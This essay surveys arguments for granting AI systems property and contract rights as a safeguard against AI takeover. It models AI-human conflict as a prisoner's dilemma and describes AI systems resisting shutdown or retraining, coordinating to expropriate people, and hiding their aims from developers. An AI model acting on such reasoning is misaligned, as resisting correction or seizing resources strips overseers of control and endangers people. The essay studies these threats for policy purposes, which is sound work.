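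Filan worried that people treat animals this way. If people thought as Assadi expects AI systems to think, they would stop killing pigs, for fear of teaching future AI systems that the strong may kill the weak. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anybody's rights either, and that most people have never considered how AI might one day treat them. Filan observed that people who work on the risks of AI have considered it, and most of them still eat meat. Assadi said the argument might be a reason for him to become a vegetarian again. People's indifference to the precedent is weak evidence about AI systems, but it suggests that a sharp line between groups can make a precedent easy to ignore.

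Assadi thinks there will be no sharp line in practice between people and AI systems. AI systems are already better than people at some tasks and very bad at others that children can do, so he expects a long period in which the two work together in the same firms. By the time people's work is worthless, AI systems would have saved and invested under the old property law, and would rely on it. He adds that the law itself could create a sharp line, because if every person can own things and every AI system is somebody's property, the systems have an obvious common cause. Rebelling slaves have sometimes massacred free people indiscriminately, as in Haiti in 1804.

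Even with equal rights, people and AI systems would differ in some clear ways. Only people would need food and breathable air, and most of them would own property but never have a chance to work again. A coalition looking for a way to separate the two groups could still use these differences.

### A game between people and AI systems

Assadi's argument relies on what AI systems want from one another, while Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) relies on what AI systems might want from people. Both arguments support much the same legal change, which is to let AI systems own property and make contracts.

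Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company gains nothing from a system that spends computing power on its own aims, so it will shut such a system down or retrain it. A system that could plan would expect this and have reason to prevent it. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would help the company, so it would have to plan for them too. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either ignores the other or attacks it, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently.

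| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People ignore AI systems** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some of what both sides want, and that striking first is better than having to defend. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

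Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving them a few basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Suppose people could still make the systems work for them, but the protections shifted 1,500 of the 5,000 to the systems. The systems would then get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling, so they would obey, and people would get 3,500.

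This peace is fragile. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the systems from rebelling, leaving them with at most 2,999. They would do better to leave the systems alone, and the systems would then attack. People would also always have a reason to take the protections back, because they lose something with every concession, and the AI systems would know this.

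Trade is different because both sides can gain. Suppose a seller values something at 1 and a buyer values it at 6. If they trade at a price of 3, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. But if neither can enforce the deal, the buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, and the seller by taking the money and not delivering, so they don't trade. A contract that a court will enforce removes both temptations. Under such a contract, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power that it could use as it liked.

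People and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract never to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case. But courts can enforce a small deal, such as one about a vaccine, and the parties can then make another. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, more than either could get from a surprise attack.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
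|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People trade** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein would also give AI systems the rights to own property and to sue, so that contracts are worth having. Without property rights, an AI system would have no reason to bargain, since its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue people who damaged it, they could get its work by threatening it instead of paying. Companies already have all three rights, although nobody thinks they share their customers' aims.

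The change makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. In the new game, a side that expects the other to trade should trade, but a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it then gets 1,000 instead of 0. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, attacking first is the better choice only if the chance that the other side attacks exceeds 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, the chance has to exceed 83%. Peace can therefore survive more suspicion when trade is worth more, but two sides that fear each other enough could still fight even though both would gain more from trading.

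Impatience matters more than Salib and Goldstein allow. They leave it out and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed before peace is the better choice. But if each side valued every trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades would be worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Peace is the better choice only if trade is frequent or valuable enough for its total value to exceed 5,000.

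Salib and Goldstein cite research on human conflicts as evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, moreover, each side had something the other continued to want.

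Trade might not protect people for long. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, which could do people great harm but couldn't be sure of winning a conflict with them. They argue that people's comparative advantage could keep their work worth buying well after AI systems surpass them at every task, though this doesn't guarantee a wage anyone could live on. Trade in land and computers could also help, but only until the systems had bought what they wanted. After that, people would have no protection under this argument.

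Conflict could start well before people's work became worthless. If the AI systems foresaw needing people for only 1,000 more deals, future trade would be worth 3,000 to them and an attack 5,000. People could make the same calculation and might attack before the systems grew stronger. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result holds only if the game has no known end.

Assadi's argument avoids this problem because it doesn't require AI systems to want anything from people, but it does require many systems that fear one another. Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't, since they treat all AI systems as one player. They think this could be accurate if the first highly capable system ran as millions of copies with the same goals. Trade could therefore protect people more at first, and the fear of precedent more later. Neither would protect people from a single system that no longer needed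 them.

### One system, or many that act as one

Assadi accepted this when he spoke to Filan. A system that could supply everything it needed would have no partners to frighten off and no reason to leave people's property alone. The same would be true of a closely coordinated group of systems that rapidly outgrew the rest of the world economy.

How likely this is depends partly on how quickly AI could improve itself. Researchers sometimes use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI systems do the research and r is above one, each doubling tends to come faster than the last. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r has recently been above one. But researchers measured r while computing power and data were also growing, and a sudden burst of improvement would have to happen without much more of either. He therefore puts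 the chance of such a burst at 5% to 10%. He wrote this around the start of 2026, before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, so the figure may now look low.

A group of AI systems might also coordinate far better than people can. Assadi doubts that they would coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree, because they can't prove what they know without giving away an advantage, or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. AI systems might jointly build another AI system to enforce their agreement, but one party could hide a weakness in it. They could also show each other their inner workings, but neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside.

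All this suggests that AI systems would still have disputes about trade, territory and much else, but it is less reassuring about whether they would steal from people. To rob a group that cannot resist, the systems would only need to agree on the target and how to divide the proceeds, and both could be fairly obvious. There may also be few independent parties. Since a few companies make the leading models, a billion AI systems might have only four or five sets of aims among them, which is uncomfortably close to the three in Grace's example.

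Filan wondered whether AI systems might develop an ability as far beyond people as language is beyond ants, and leave people out because they lack it. Assadi borrowed a reply from Grace, who thinks the main reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might well pay them to clean the insides of pipes. People do understand offers, so more sophisticated parties could keep dealing with them at people's level. Assadi says Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it uses contracts and software he could never follow.

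But Amazon has to obey courts and police that it does not control, and the ice-cream seller helps elect the government that runs them. His safety shows that very unequal parties can live under one law if somebody stronger than both enforces it. With far stronger AI, the enforcers would be other AI systems, and whether they would enforce the law is the point in dispute.

Filan's worry about a chain reaction of seizures becomes more serious as the number of independent systems grows. If each of 100 systems independently had a 0.5% chance of trying to rob people, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%, and with 1,000 systems it is over 99%. So although a secret majority is harder to assemble among many systems, it is almost certain that at least one will try alone. People would then depend on how the other systems responded to the first thief. If they punished it, the precedent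 would strengthen the law, but if they did nothing, each would learn that people's property could be taken.

### Taking a little at a time

The arguments from precedent are about sudden and total seizure, but owners rarely lose their property that way. A tax of 3% a year on idle wealth would leave the pensioner after 30 years with about 40% of what she would otherwise have had. AI systems could also allow compulsory purchase of land for data centres at the previous year's price. If land prices were rising by 20% a year, every seller would lose a sixth of the land's value. Nobody would have broken a law, and each rule could apply equally to people and AI systems.

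In principle, fear of setting a precedent protects people against small losses as well as large ones. If people own 2% of wealth and AI systems own the rest, a 3% levy on people's property would increase the AI systems' holdings by about 0.06%, while the precedent would threaten each system with a 3% levy of its own. As before, raising the risk of such a levy by about two percentage points would be enough to deter them. But that fear would be harder to create, because governments tax property all the time and nobody takes one more tax as a sign that property rights are ending.

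AI systems that expected to live on their savings might oppose taxes on savings for selfish reasons, much as people nearing retirement oppose cuts to pensions. They would have no selfish reason to oppose a rule that burdened only people, such as a charge on land used for housing. A human pensioner would therefore be safest if any rule that hurt her would hurt retired AI systems just as much.

Assadi allows for partial losses. He told Filan that Thomas Jefferson's government pressed Native Americans to give up most of their land in return for farming tools and training, and called this economically rational but not just. He expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property. He would count such a world as a success compared with extinction, but someone living on a small pension might not survive even a moderate loss.

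Some supporters of AI property rights hope that taxes on AI systems would support people. Workers today support millions of retired strangers, mostly because paying tax is easier than emigrating or going to prison, and AI systems might pay for the same reason. But retirees and their children can also vote to protect that support. AI systems could legally campaign to change the tax, and they would be much better at campaigning than the people who depended on it.

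### The danger of rich AI systems

AI systems that owned property would have more to lose in a conflict, but they could also use their wealth to prepare for one by buying computers, hiring people and paying for lobbying. Suppose this raised the value of a surprise attack in Salib and Goldstein's game from 5,000 to 8,000. It would then take 2,667 trades, instead of 1,667, to make peace the better choice, so trade would have to grow at least as fast as the systems' ability to win a war.

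A reader of the forum post *AI rights for human safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that much depends on whether people stay better at producing some things, at least relative to what else they could do. He also pointed to "cost disease", the tendency of work that doesn't become more productive to take a growing share of spending. If people kept preferring human nurses and teachers, for example, more of the money could go to people. But it is unclear why AI systems with their own aims would spend much on human nurses or teachers.

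Assadi believes AI systems will control most property whatever legal rights they have, because they will earn and invest more than people do. If he is right, refusing them rights would not keep people in charge for long, and would give the systems a grievance. But the law could greatly affect how fast control shifted. If the dangerous period is when people still own a lot but can no longer defend it, a slower transfer might make that period longer or give people time to prepare for it.

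Companies might also stop building AI systems that could keep their own wages. Filan has suggested that AI rights would amount to a hidden pause on AI development. Assadi answered that a company could train its systems to want to hand over their earnings, or could keep a legal share of them, perhaps as a tax. He counts the first option as an advantage, because a company would profit from aligning its systems instead of leaving everyone else to bear the risk of a revolt. Filan replied that a company able to train its systems this way could make them safe in other ways, and would hardly need AI rights. Assadi expects the first systems to be easy to align but thinks their successors' values could drift, and he wants the property system in place before that happens. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights would help the economy as a whole, an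 argument that might persuade governments that don't expect a revolt.

When asked in conversation for a number, Assadi guessed that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5% to 10% if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He did not derive these figures from a model. Although he is one of the strongest supporters of AI property rights, he claims only that they might halve the risk.

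It would be hard to know when to grant AI systems property rights. Assadi does not think present systems should own anything, because they lack lasting aims, and he would wait for systems whose aims stay the same across situations. But a system that already had such aims might hide them if it expected its developer to remove them, so governments might not know when to act. A government that granted the rights too early would also find the decision hard to reverse, because taking back the systems' property would itself be expropriation by people and would show every AI system that the law does not protect owners who lose political support.
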